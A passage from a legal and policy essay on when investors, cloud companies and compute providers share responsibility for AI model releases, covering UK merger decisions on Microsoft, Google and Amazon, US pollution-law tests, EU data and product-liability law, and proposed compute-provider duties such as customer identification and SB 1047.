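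"Policy" means how a company behaves in the market, including its strategy and commercial aims. According to the law firm Willkie's *Government proposes reset of the UK's competition regime* (2026), a stake of 25% or more generally gives material influence. Roughly that share of votes can block a special resolution, which needs a 75% majority. A smaller stake can be enough alongside something else, such as a board seat.

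The CMA looks at how things work in practice as well as at the documents. If few shareholders attend meetings, a stake below 25% may be enough to block a resolution. A lender may have influence if it could threaten to withdraw its loans unless the company follows a certain policy. The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), its decision on Google's parent company, adds that a company may become less willing to pursue some strategies because it expects them to cause conflict with the investor. A veto can therefore matter even if nobody uses it, as Microsoft's probably did in the bargaining over OpenAI's restructuring.

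For AI companies, the CMA also considers contracts for computing power, distribution and joint development. It mainly asks whether these contracts make the developer so dependent on its partner that the partner can influence the developer's commercial policy. Microsoft's agreements with Mistral, a French developer, did not make Mistral that dependent, according to Linklaters' *The rise of 'intelligent' partnerships*.

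### Microsoft and OpenAI

The CMA opened its investigation in December 2023, shortly after Altman's dismissal and return. It suspected that Microsoft's material influence over OpenAI had become de facto control. Microsoft conceded during the investigation that it had been able to influence OpenAI materially since 2019.

OpenAI at first denied even that. In September 2024 it changed its position and described Microsoft's hold over five "critical inputs", although the CMA redacted the details as confidential in the published decision. By then the two companies had begun to disagree about OpenAI's restructuring, which gave OpenAI a reason to emphasise Microsoft's power. Because OpenAI had also had reasons to play that power down earlier, the CMA relied heavily on the companies' internal documents.

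Microsoft had few formal rights over how OpenAI was run. Under the 2019 and 2021 agreements it could appoint a director to the nonprofit's board, but it never did, and the 2023 agreements dropped the right. Its remaining vetoes were mostly standard investor protections. Yet the internal documents showed regular contact between senior managers, and Microsoft had used its position as the largest funder to exert "considerable influence" over OpenAI's commercial policy.

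Microsoft could also put pressure on OpenAI through its supply of computing power. As the only supplier, it could affect how well OpenAI sold its models and whether OpenAI could work with businesses that used other clouds. In January 2025 the companies relaxed this exclusivity, which the CMA thought made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft.

Microsoft also had rights over how OpenAI used its technology. In early 2023 OpenAI approached Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, but the collaboration did not go ahead. When Apple wanted to put ChatGPT into its devices, however, Microsoft seems to have been content to let OpenAI make the deal.

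The published decision contains one sentence about releases, which begins "Neither Party can make OpenAI's models". The CMA removed the rest of the sentence. The missing words may concern open release, which the companies' earlier contracts seem to have restricted, but this is a guess.

The CMA called Microsoft "an influential actor, rather than a driver" in the events of November 2023. It thought Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but OpenAI's own staff had organised the petition to bring him back, and Microsoft had very little direct contact with the directors. The CMA also found that Microsoft's role in choosing the new board was not decisive. Nadella and Scott rejected some board candidates in texts that became public in Musk's lawsuit, which makes Microsoft look more active than the CMA's description suggests. However, the CMA may already have read those texts,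 and it was assessing whether Microsoft could determine OpenAI's policy in 2025.

The CMA concluded that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence over OpenAI but not de facto control. OpenAI had found new investors, obtained computing power elsewhere and made deals that did not suit Microsoft. Because Microsoft had not gained control, there was no new merger to review. The CMA could have reviewed the original material influence only soon after Microsoft acquired it, and by 2023 it was too late.

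Microsoft therefore had about as much influence over OpenAI as the law recognises below control, even without a seat on the board. However, the evidence for that influence concerns OpenAI's commercial plans. The CMA found that OpenAI decided which models to develop, and the CMA's published reasoning does not describe Microsoft delaying or approving a model on safety grounds.

### Google, Amazon and Anthropic

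In November 2024 the CMA decided that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic. Google owned non-voting shares in Anthropic and had lent it money that could convert into more shares. It also supplied computing power and sold Claude through its cloud. A side letter, first signed in October 2022, gave Google the right to consult and advise Anthropic's management on significant business issues. The CMA learned of the letter only in April 2024, while investigating Amazon.

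The CMA accepted that consultation rights could in principle contribute to influence, but gave three reasons why Google's were not enough. First, other investors had the same or similar rights and might want Anthropic to do different things. Second, Anthropic bought computing power from Amazon as well as Google, sold its models through several channels and raised money from many investors. Third, none of the main contracts required Google's consent before Anthropic could act.

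The internal documents supported this conclusion. Google and Anthropic were in frequent contact, but mostly about technical work, and the CMA found no sign that Anthropic deferred to Google's interests. Google's expertise might have swayed other shareholders, but Amazon and several others had considerable expertise themselves.

Amazon had similar consultation rights. It was also entitled to hear first about any possible change of control at Anthropic, so that it could make a counteroffer. According to Competition Intelligence (2024), a blog on competition law, the CMA again accepted that such rights could in principle contribute to material influence. But it never decided whether Amazon had such influence, because Anthropic was too small in the UK. The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* states that Anthropic's UK turnover was no more than £70 million, the threshold at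 the time, and that the two companies together did not supply 25% of any category of goods or services there.

Those thresholds screen out deals that hardly affect UK customers, regardless of how much influence Amazon had. CMA guidance from December 2025 puts the turnover threshold at £100 million, which Anthropic has probably passed. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO* reports revenue of $16.29 billion for the first half of 2026, and about 1% of that coming from the UK would be enough to meet the threshold. The CMA normally has four months to act on a completed deal, so it could not revisit Amazon's early investments, but it could examine a later deal that gave Amazon more influence.

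### What the US staff found

The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer protection law, studied the same partnerships. In January 2024 it ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to provide information about them. Its staff published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* a year later.

The staff found that the cloud companies had obtained, to varying degrees:

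- significant equity and a share of the developers' revenue
- rights to be consulted, some rights of control, and exclusivity
- commitments by the developers to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's own cloud
- access to technical and business information that was not public

The staff worried that these terms could harm competition by making it harder for developers to switch cloud providers and for rivals to get computing power and skilled engineers. They did not conclude that anyone had broken the law.

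The staff worried about access to information because a cloud company might use a developer's secrets to improve its own products. Access also matters for release decisions, because a company that receives such information has less excuse for not knowing about a model's dangers. How much less depends on what it receives, since test results could reveal far more about a model's safety than sales forecasts would.

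### A large stake with no votes

A test that counts only board seats and votes would miss Google's stake in Anthropic. Google owned 14% of the company in early 2025, and its agreements capped its stake at 15%, according to court filings described in Android Police's *Court documents show Google is heavily invested in AI startup Anthropic*. It had no votes, no board seat and no right to send an observer.

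Google's position was much the same when Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. It was due to own 13.7% of the company after the listing. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* valued that stake at roughly $125 billion to $140 billion, including about $10 billion in shares Google agreed to buy at the listing price. The whole stake is Class N stock, which has no votes while Google holds it. According to Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026), the shares become ordinary voting shares if Google sells them to an unrelated buyer.

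Google has no votes at Anthropic. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the company's seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters through a single special share. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects and removes a majority of the directors. Under a board-based test, responsibility would fall on the founders, the trust and the directors, and Google would bear none.

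But Google can still make life easier or harder for Anthropic through its money, its computing power and its sales of Claude.

The CMA looked at most of these connections in 2024 and still found no material influence, the same answer that counting votes gives. The two methods could give different answers if the facts changed. If Anthropic lost its other cloud suppliers and came to depend on Google for nearly all its computing power, Google would still have no votes, but the CMA could well find material influence. A count of votes also wouldn't reflect a new clause requiring Google's consent before each launch.

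### Commercial influence and blame

A finding of material influence gives the CMA the power to examine whether a deal will harm competition. It does not mean that a company has done anything wrong. The finding would have been the same if Microsoft had a great deal of influence over OpenAI's choice of business partners and none over its safety tests.

A company can also meet the test simply by having the ability to influence, without using that ability, knowing about any danger or contributing to any harm. By contrast, Amazon's warning about Claude Fable 5 had a large effect on a release even though the CMA had never found that Amazon could influence Anthropic's policy. A merger inquiry would not normally look for a single phone call to the government.

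A regulator's decision not to investigate is no defence either. The CMA said that its lack of jurisdiction over Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI was not a finding that the partnership raised no competition concerns. The decision is even weaker evidence that Microsoft had no responsibility for OpenAI's models.

Merger decisions are still useful evidence of what a party could do, because competition authorities can demand internal documents that journalists and injured people may never see. Someone trying to establish Microsoft's role in a launch could start with the CMA's account of Microsoft's power, but would need separate evidence of what the company knew about the model and what it did in response.

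### Who ran the polluting plant

American environmental law has a test that focuses on the harmful activity itself. *United States v. Bestfoods*, a 1998 Supreme Court case, concerned a Michigan chemical plant that had contaminated the ground around it. CPC International, later renamed Bestfoods, had owned the plant through a subsidiary from 1965 to 1972. The federal government had spent years cleaning up the site and wanted CPC to help pay.

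Under the federal clean-up law, the "operator" of a polluting facility is liable. The trial judge had looked at how closely CPC controlled its subsidiary, including through CPC people on the subsidiary's board. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this approach. "The question is not whether the parent operates the subsidiary," Justice David Souter wrote, but whether it operates the facility.

To be an operator, a company must manage, direct or conduct operations related to pollution, such as waste disposal or decisions about complying with environmental rules. Sharing directors with a subsidiary does not prove that a parent company did this, because courts presume that someone who works for both companies is acting for the subsidiary when doing the subsidiary's business. A parent can monitor its subsidiary's performance, supervise its budget and set general policies without becoming an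 operator, because investors normally do those things.

The most important person in the case was G. R. D. Williams, CPC's director of governmental and environmental affairs. He held no position at the subsidiary, but he took a prominent part in dealing with the plant's toxic waste. The Supreme Court sent the case back so that the lower courts could examine his role.

The clean-up law aims to make those responsible for pollution pay for it, and *Bestfoods* reconciles that aim with the ordinary rule that a parent company doesn't owe its subsidiary's debts. The same distinction would help with AI. The number of Microsoft engineers who built a supercomputer for OpenAI would be weak evidence of Microsoft's responsibility for GPT-4's release. A Microsoft employee on the joint safety board who helped decide whether GPT-4 was ready would be much closer to Williams.

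CPC owned the subsidiary that owned the plant. Microsoft is a separate company with a minority stake, so a court would not start by suspecting that it was in charge. But the *Bestfoods* test for whether a company operated a facility does not depend on ownership, which makes it easier to apply to Microsoft's situation.

### Lenders that monitor and lenders that manage

The same clean-up law contains an exemption for lenders. It grew out of *United States v. Fleet Factors* (1990), in which a finance company had lent money to a Georgia cloth-printing business that went bankrupt and left toxic chemicals behind. A federal appeals court said a lender could be liable if it was involved enough in management to suggest that it *could* affect hazardous waste decisions if it chose to.

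Banks were alarmed because a lender usually has some power over a borrower in trouble. Congress narrowed the law in 1996, and the exemption now protects a lender that holds property as security and does not participate in management. Participation means actually taking part in the facility's affairs, not "merely having the capacity to influence, or the unexercised right to control" its operations.

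While the borrower still has the property, a lender loses protection if it takes over decisions about environmental compliance, so that it has become responsible for how the borrower handles waste. It also loses protection if it acts like a manager in charge of day-to-day compliance, or of nearly all the facility's other operations. It keeps protection if it:

- requires the borrower to promise to obey environmental law
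- inspects the property and monitors compliance
- demands that the borrower clean up a spill
- gives financial advice to prevent a default
- renegotiates the loan or enforces its terms

Congress wanted banks to keep lending to businesses that handle chemicals, and the exemption encourages this without discouraging banks from monitoring their borrowers. Similar protection could allow an investor in an AI developer to require outside testing, read the results and withhold the next payment if the developer broke its promises. The investor would become responsible for a release only if it began deciding which safeguards were good enough.

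This line seems sensible for lending, but it can protect a party that knows about a danger and does nothing. A bank that watched a borrower pour poison into a river and kept collecting interest could still qualify for the exemption. If the rule applied to AI unchanged, a chip maker that guarantees a developer's loans would get the same protection.

### Joint controllers of personal data

European data protection law has a broader test. It places most duties on the "controller", whoever determines, alone or jointly with others, why and how personal data is processed (the "purposes and means"). The European Court of Justice has interpreted "controller" broadly to give people effective and complete protection.

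*Wirtschaftsakademie* (2018) concerned a German education company with a Facebook page. Facebook placed cookies on visitors' devices and gave the company anonymous statistics about its audience. A German regulator ordered the company to take down the page because neither it nor Facebook had told visitors about this data collection. The company replied that it was not responsible for what Facebook did with the data.

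The court held that the company was a joint controller even though it never saw the personal data itself. Merely having a Facebook account would not have made it one, but by creating the page the company had given Facebook the opportunity to collect the data, and it could choose which audience characteristics the statistics covered. The court added that joint controllers need not be equally responsible, since they may be involved at different stages and to different degrees.

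*Fashion ID* (2019) developed the idea of stages. An online clothes shop had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website. The button sent visitors' data to Facebook even if they never clicked it or had no Facebook account. The court held that the shop was jointly responsible for collecting the data and sending it to Facebook, because it had chosen to include the button and benefited from the publicity. The shop was not responsible for what Facebook did with the data afterwards, since it had no say in that.

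Limiting responsibility to a stage would suit AI releases, because a release also involves several decisions. A cloud company that helps decide when its customers get a model could share responsibility for that decision without being responsible for how the developer trained the model or offers it elsewhere. For example, if Amazon kept selling Fable 5 after learning of a severe fault, it could share responsibility for those sales only.

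The court set a low bar for helping to determine the means, since adding a button to a website was enough. Supplying thousands of chips to a developer might seem to meet it easily. But a shop that adds the button decides to send its own visitors' data to Facebook, whereas a chip maker usually knows nothing about a particular model. Courts would need to require some real choice about the release itself, or the test would make nearly every supplier a joint decision-maker. An ordinary compute provider has more in common with what European law calls processors, which are companies that only process data on someone else's instructions.

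### The same conduct under four tests

The four tests would treat the same behaviour differently. The table shows the likely results if each one applied to an AI release.

| What the outside party does | Material influence | *Bestfoods* | Lender exemption | Joint controllership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds a veto but never uses it | Can count, because the ability is enough | Does not count | Does not count | Probably does not count |
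| Inspects the developer and asks for safeguards | Counts little by itself | Does not count if investors normally do it | Does not count | May count if it shapes the release |
| Reviews a model and must approve its launch | Can count | Probably counts | Probably counts | Probably counts, for the launch only |

Merger law counts an unused veto as influence because a developer may avoid asking for things it expects its partner to refuse. The lender exemption ignores unused vetoes because a bank would otherwise be liable for powers it had never had a reason to use. Both positions suit their purposes, since a merger review costs a company much less than cleaning up a chemical plant.

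An unused veto over a release should probably count toward finding that a company had a duty to act, but not be enough by itself to make the company pay compensation. If the company received a serious warning before a launch it could have stopped, it is fair to ask why it didn't stop it. Making it pay for every harm from every model it could have blocked would be much harsher, and would give sensible companies a reason not to want a veto.

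None of these tests gives much weight to what a party knew, which is central to aiding and abetting, so they can't replace an inquiry into that knowledge. A company could meet the *Bestfoods* test by helping to decide on the release of a model that everyone reasonably believed to be safe, though it would not be much to blame for that decision.

### How a count of board seats goes wrong

A board-based test can miss a supplier with a veto. Suppose a developer buys all its computing power from one company, and the contract requires that company's consent before each launch. The test would not identify the supplier, which has no shares or directors in the developer, even though it could block a release. Microsoft's known vetoes covered corporate transactions, not launches, but the CMA still recognised its influence over OpenAI, which would not have appeared in a list of directors.

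The opposite mistake is to hold a director responsible for a release they knew nothing about. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, its then directors Toner and McCauley had formal authority over the company but no opportunity to use it, because they did not know about the launch. American courts generally hold a director personally liable to an injured third party only if the director took part in the wrongful act, so board membership alone would not make either of them liable.

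The best reply is that directors ought to find out. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires boards to make a good-faith effort to have some system for learning about serious risks. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) arose from an outbreak of listeria in ice cream, after which three people died. The state's Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the manufacturer's directors because he alleged that the board had no process for overseeing food safety.

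A director of an AI company who never asked how it approves models should not be able to plead ignorance. But the director would be responsible for failing to set up an oversight system, not for the launch itself. A director who did ask and got a misleading answer could still plead ignorance. Under Delaware's rule, any money recovered goes to the company, not to the people it harmed.

Anthropic's structure creates a similar problem one step further from the release decision. The Financial Express reports that the Long-Term Benefit Trust has a great deal of power over who sits on the board but no role in daily management. A test that covered anyone who can appoint a majority of directors would make the trustees responsible for every Claude release, including releases they had never heard of. It would be fairer to judge them on whether they choose careful directors and remove careless ones.

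### Uncertainty and the reward for ignorance

Tests that look at what a company actually does are much harder to predict. The CMA admits that there is no "bright line" between material influence and de facto control. Macfarlanes' *Open and shut* points out that the CMA's Microsoft inquiry took 15 months, mostly on whether it had the power to investigate. The partnership changed so much in that time that the CMA was partly judging a different relationship from the one it set out to examine.

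Businesses have complained about this. According to the CMA's *Summary of responses* to a consultation, they welcomed its confirmation that stakes below 25% are unlikely to give material influence without other factors. Clifford Chance, another law firm, pointed to a footnote in the draft guidance of June 2025, under which economic dependence, exclusivity or a close relationship would not be enough, even together, unless they gave the acquirer the ability to influence strategic commercial decisions. This clarifies what the CMA has to prove, but a company still has to guess whether it has that ability.

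In January 2026 the government proposed a closed list of factors for the CMA to consider. Davis Polk thought this would make the test somewhat more predictable but still leave the CMA with wide discretion, because the factors are broad. One of them is whether the companies have "consultancy arrangements", which could cover many ordinary contracts.

Uncertainty would be a bigger problem for a release. Fable 5 was withdrawn three days after its launch. A cloud company that learns of a dangerous fault needs to know that afternoon whether it has a duty to act, and a ruling 15 months later would come too late. Compensation can wait, since courts regularly decide after the event whether somebody behaved reasonably. So it would make sense to define duties by simple facts, such as a written approval right or a specific warning, and leave the harder questions about influence until courts decide compensation.

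The other serious objection is that these tests can reward a company for staying ignorant. In *Bestfoods*, the strongest evidence against the parent company, CPC, was that it had sent someone to deal with the toxic waste. If CPC had paid no attention, it would have had a better defence, and the plant might have polluted even more. Google's research into LaMDA's risks likewise became evidence against it in the Character.AI case.

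Merger law has a similar effect. Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, during the investigation, and the CMA later counted this among the signs that Microsoft's influence had limits. The change may have been good for competition, but for safety it meant that OpenAI's largest investor could no longer listen to the board's discussions.

A board-based test has this weakness too, because an investor can avoid responsibility by declining a seat, but then loses the information that comes with it. The lender exemption is a better solution because it establishes in advance that inspecting a borrower and demanding repairs won't make a lender liable, so fear of liability gives the lender no reason to avoid looking. *Wirtschaftsakademie* instead removes an advantage of not looking, since the company could not escape its duties just because it had never seen the data.

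A rule for AI releases could protect outside parties that review a model and pass on what they find, without excusing those that deliberately avoid finding out. Export law similarly does not excuse a chip seller that "self-blinds". The rule would still need a standard for how much review is enough. Microsoft could reasonably read OpenAI's test results before putting a model into Bing, but a company that only rents out a data center may have no right to see them.

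## Laws and bills that place duties on compute providers

Courts and competition authorities usually assess a company's influence after the event, but a legislature can set duties in advance for every company of a certain kind. Since 2023, researchers and lawmakers have proposed duties for companies that rent out large amounts of computing power, mainly so that governments can learn who is training powerful models. Most of these proposals have stalled or failed, and hardly any would have affected a decision to release a model.

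### Four roles for a compute provider

The most detailed proposal comes from Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*. They want compute providers to act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers, much as banks look out for money laundering and airlines check passengers' identities. A provider would have four roles:

- As a securer, it protects models and data from theft and sabotage.
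- As a record keeper, it stores basic information about who used how much computing power, which can help investigators after an accident.
- As a verifier, it checks who its customers are and whether what they told regulators matches what its machines are doing.
- As an enforcer, it limits or cuts off computing power when a customer breaks the rules.

The provider would disclose most of its records only when the law required it. A regulator would also deal with fewer companies, since a handful of providers serve many developers.

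Enforcement is the role closest to a release decision. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could refuse to run a model whose developer lacks a licence, or ask for proof of government approval before the model goes on the market. But the United States has no such licence, and the June 2026 executive order ruled out using its provisions to create one. Without a public rule, a provider can enforce only its own terms of service, which can be as vague as Musk's condition about harming humanity.

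A compute provider can also help once a model is in use. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) suggests a direct line of communication between law enforcement and compute providers, and a shared plan that sets out who must tell whom about an incident and who may act. A developer can respond more narrowly, for example by blocking certain users or switching off one feature, while a provider can mostly just shut the model down. Shutdown is still valuable when anyone can download the model, because a company whose servers are running a harmful copy can stop it and may be able to tell the police who rented the servers.

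### What a provider can see

Compute providers already keep billing and maintenance records that show who is paying, which chips the customer has rented and for how long. They can also measure power use and traffic between machines.

A provider can use these figures to estimate how much computing a customer has done, by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the rental time and the share of that speed the customer used. For example, a cluster that can perform 10^20 operations a second and runs at 34% of its top speed, a rate Heim and colleagues use in one of their examples, would need about 34 days to perform 10^26 operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report training runs above that amount.

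A provider can also often recognise a large training run. During training, tens of thousands of chips work at a fairly steady rate and exchange little data with the internet, whereas a model answering customers exchanges data with them constantly. In one experiment that Heim and colleagues describe, software used this kind of technical data to distinguish ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy. But the researchers had mostly run the workloads themselves on a few kinds of hardware, and a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

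Without access to the customer's code and data, a provider can't tell which model is running, what data went into it or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. These facts matter most for a release. SpaceX could probably tell that Anthropic was training something very large in Memphis, but not whether the result was safe to release. A provider can easily close a customer's account, but it needs the customer's help to shut down one dangerous model and leave the others running.

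Some newer chips have a sealed area that could let a developer prove it ran a test without revealing the model. In 2024 the technique still needed a lot of work before anyone could rely on it commercially.

Amazon knows more when it sells Claude through its own cloud, because it knows which model each customer has chosen. Heim and colleagues exclude services that sell access to ready-made models from their definition of a compute provider, so the limits they describe on what a provider can know fit SpaceX's position much better than Amazon's.

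### Privacy, evasion and self-supply

Customers may not want a cloud company to watch them for a government. Heim and colleagues reply that their scheme covers only a few very large companies, and that European privacy law mainly protects individuals. This is a fair reply about privacy but a weaker one about trade secrets. A foreign developer could reasonably worry about what the US government might learn from an American provider's records, and might move to a provider in a country with weaker rules.

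A developer could also split a training run between several providers so that each one's share is too small to be reported. Heim and colleagues think this would be difficult. A new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much computing as the last, so if the reporting threshold is just above the present generation, a developer would need more than ten large providers to stay below it at each one. Providers could catch some of these attempts by comparing records, but sharing customer information with competitors may raise problems under competition law.

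Evasion is a bigger worry with unknown developers than with the companies in the recent cases. Customer identification might reveal a developer that regulators had never heard of, but it would add little to what they know about OpenAI or Anthropic. Anthropic, for example, has already told its investors that it trains models on rented computers.

The hardest objection to answer is that many developers supply their own compute. Google and Meta run their own data centres, and SpaceX trains Grok in its own. Heim and colleagues would apply the same rules to internal use, but a company's check on itself is a poor substitute for an independent one. They suggest government inspections, protection for whistleblowers and possibly licences for the providers themselves.

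A provider that is separate from the developer may not be very independent either. Microsoft, Amazon and Google own large stakes in developers that use their clouds, and all three also develop models. Heim and colleagues warn that close partners have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" because both gain from rapid progress. A provider that competes with its customer might be too eager to find a violation. Clear rules about when to report or cut off a customer would reduce both dangers by leaving the provider less to decide, but they would not help much if the provider failed to report what it saw.

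### Identifying customers

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the US government extend "know your customer", the rule that banks must establish who their clients are, to compute providers. Providers would have to identify anyone renting more than a set amount of computing power, keep records, report high-risk customers and refuse those the government had barred. The threshold would change as training methods became more efficient. The paper focuses mainly on the development of models and leaves the computing power used to run finished models for later work.

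On 29 January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required US cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers. According to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*, the rule was meant to carry out a 2021 order on cyberattacks and parts of Biden's AI order. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* notes that the definition of such models could cover every sufficiently large model, because the rule left the technical details to the commerce secretary.

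The proposal was both too broad and too narrow for the purpose Heim and colleagues had in mind. It required identity checks on all foreign customers, including those with no interest in AI, and critics said the checks would invade privacy and do little against hackers. It did not require checks on American customers, although an American company could just as easily produce a dangerous model.

The rule was still a proposal in March 2025, according to AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies. By then President Trump had revoked Biden's AI order, which removed part of the reason for the rule. The November 2026 export rule on remote access now requires chip sellers to ask about some of the same customers, but it is meant to keep computing power from certain countries, not to check whether models are safe.

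### California's SB 1047

California came closer to regulating compute providers in 2024. The legislature passed SB 1047, a bill mostly about developers that also had a section on anyone operating a large computing cluster. The text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) defines such a cluster as one capable of at least 10^20 operations a second, with very fast connections between its machines. The operator's duties began when a customer used enough computing power to train a "covered model", which initially meant one that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million. The operator had to have procedures to:

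- record the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model
- repeat these checks each time if the customer came back for that much computing power
- keep the internet addresses from which the customer logged in, and the times
- keep records of all this for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request
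- be able to promptly shut down any resources used to train or run the customer's models

The last duty covered computers running a finished model as well as those used for training. But the bill required only that operators be able to shut them down. It did not say when an operator had to do so, who could order a shutdown, or what the operator should do about hospitals or power companies that relied on the model. Developers, by contrast, had to describe the conditions for a shutdown in their safety plans and consider the disruption to critical infrastructure.

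The bill left the release decision with the developer but barred it from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. It did not require cluster operators to look at the developer's assessment or to refuse to host a model that failed it.

The fines for operators were small. A first violation could cost up to $50,000, which is less than two minutes' rent under Anthropic's original lease with SpaceX. Fines for related violations could total at most $10 million. The attorney general could also seek damages and court orders, which would probably have worried a large cloud company more.

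One provision might have made a developer's parent or sister companies liable. It required courts to impose joint and several liability on affiliated companies that had unreasonably arranged their structure to avoid liability, if this would have frustrated a claim. Each company could then have to pay the whole loss and recover the others' shares from them. Megan Garcia alleged a similar arrangement between Google and Character.AI. A minority investor such as Microsoft would probably not have counted as an affiliate.

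Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he questioned whether regulation should be based on the cost and amount of computing. He thought that focusing on the largest models could give people a false sense of security. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

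That is a reasonable objection to rules for developers, who know what their models can do and where customers will use them. It is much weaker against the duties on cluster operators, who usually can't see what a model is for but can measure the amount of computing quite well. A threshold based on computing is therefore one of the few they could apply.

### The state laws that followed

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, kept some ideas from the earlier bill SB 1047 but dropped the duties on private computing cluster operators, such as checking their customers. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model. Developers must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent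 threat, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The law also plans a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

To decide whether a developer is "large" under SB 53, the state adds the revenue of companies that control the developer or that it controls. This affects the developer's duties but places none on those other companies. The state doesn't add the revenue of a large investor that lacks control.

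SB 1047 would have protected whistleblowers employed by a developer or by its contractors and subcontractors, while SB 53 protects those employed by frontier developers. An engineer at a company that only rents out computers would therefore have to rely on more general whistleblower law when reporting that a customer was hiding a serious fault.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also places its main duties on large developers. These laws can cover a cloud company that trains its own frontier model, but only for that model. Google, for example, has duties in California for Gemini but not for Claude, even though it hosts and sells Claude and owns a large part of Anthropic.

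### Who counts as a provider under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model. A provider is a person or organisation that develops such a model, or has somebody else develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark, whether or not users pay. Supplying compute does not make a company a provider in this sense.

OpenAI and Anthropic are therefore the providers of their models. A data centre that rents them computers normally isn't a provider, because it neither develops the model nor markets it under its own name. An investor or government that pays for the work isn't one either. For example, the National Science Foundation would not become the provider of a model that Ai2 develops and publishes as its own. But a company that paid a laboratory to build a model and then released it under the company's own name would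 be the provider, even if it had never trained anything.

A reseller usually falls outside the Act too. Amazon sells Claude as Anthropic's model, so Anthropic remains the provider. The Act places duties on distributors, but it defines them as companies that supply AI systems, meaning finished applications, not general-purpose models. When Microsoft builds an OpenAI model into Copilot, it has its own duties as the provider of an AI system.

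The EU AI Act uses computing power mainly to classify models. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect both the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. A developer that rents its computers needs the data centre's help to protect that infrastructure, so the Act affects the data centre indirectly, through its contract with the developer. A separate EU cybersecurity law, the NIS2 Directive, already requires cloud and data-centre companies to manage security risks and report significant incidents. Of the four roles that Heim and colleagues describe, securing the infrastructure is the one European law comes closest to requiring.

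The Act also affects release decisions directly, because the Commission can ask a model's developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. If the developer refuses, the Act doesn't require a cloud company to stop hosting the model.

### Hosted compute as part of a product

The EU's new Product Liability Directive could make compute providers pay for harm. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and EU countries had until that date to write it into national law. A victim has to show that a product was defective and caused damage, but not that anyone was careless. The directive covers injuries, including medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data.

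Software counts as a product, including software used through the cloud. This removes the argument OpenAI has raised in California, that ChatGPT is a service. The maker of a defective component can be liable along with the maker of the whole product. A component can be a "related service", which is a digital service connected to a product that would lose one or more of its functions without it.

Hosted compute seems to fit these words, because any copy of Claude running on SpaceX's servers would stop if those servers stopped. The component must also have become part of the product within the manufacturer's control. This includes cases where the manufacturer agreed to a third party supplying it, as a developer does when it signs a lease for servers.

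But the directive's introduction suggests the opposite. Its examples of related services include live traffic data for a navigation system and a service that controls the temperature of a smart fridge, which both help determine what the product does. It excludes internet access because that isn't part of the product within the manufacturer's control. Rented computing power falls between the two, and a court could reasonably decide either way. A developer has much more control over its servers than over its customers' internet connections, but the servers don't contribute any content or judgement.

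Even if hosted compute counts as a component, the provider would rarely have to pay damages for a bad release. The component must be defective and must have made the product defective. Servers that correctly run a badly designed model are not defective, and a component maker has a defence when the defect comes from the design of the larger product. A claim against the provider would be much stronger if faulty servers switched off a safety filter, or if weak security let an attacker alter the model. The provider and the developer could then be jointly and severally liable, so a victim could recover the full amount from whichever had more money.

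Computers used only for training are even harder to treat as a component. They help to make the model but are not connected to it when someone uses it, much as a factory's machine tools are not part of the car. An investor isn't liable for funding a product unless it also had the product made and sold it under its own name.

A cloud company faces more liability risk from reselling a model than from hosting it. When a manufacturer is outside the EU, the directive lets victims claim against the importer, and in some cases against a distributor that fails to identify somebody in the EU who can be sued. A cloud company that sells an American developer's model to European customers might count as an importer or such a distributor, even if its servers worked perfectly.

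The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let people bring product liability claims over harm from defective AI systems. It is aimed at developers and, in narrower circumstances, at the companies that deploy their systems. A company that only rents out computers doesn't fit either description well. If the bill hasn't passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and the sponsors of any new liability bill can reconsider whether to cover suppliers. If a new bill leaves suppliers out, its wording on existing state law could either preserve or block the claims that people like Adams's family bring against them.

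### Duties at training, hosting and release

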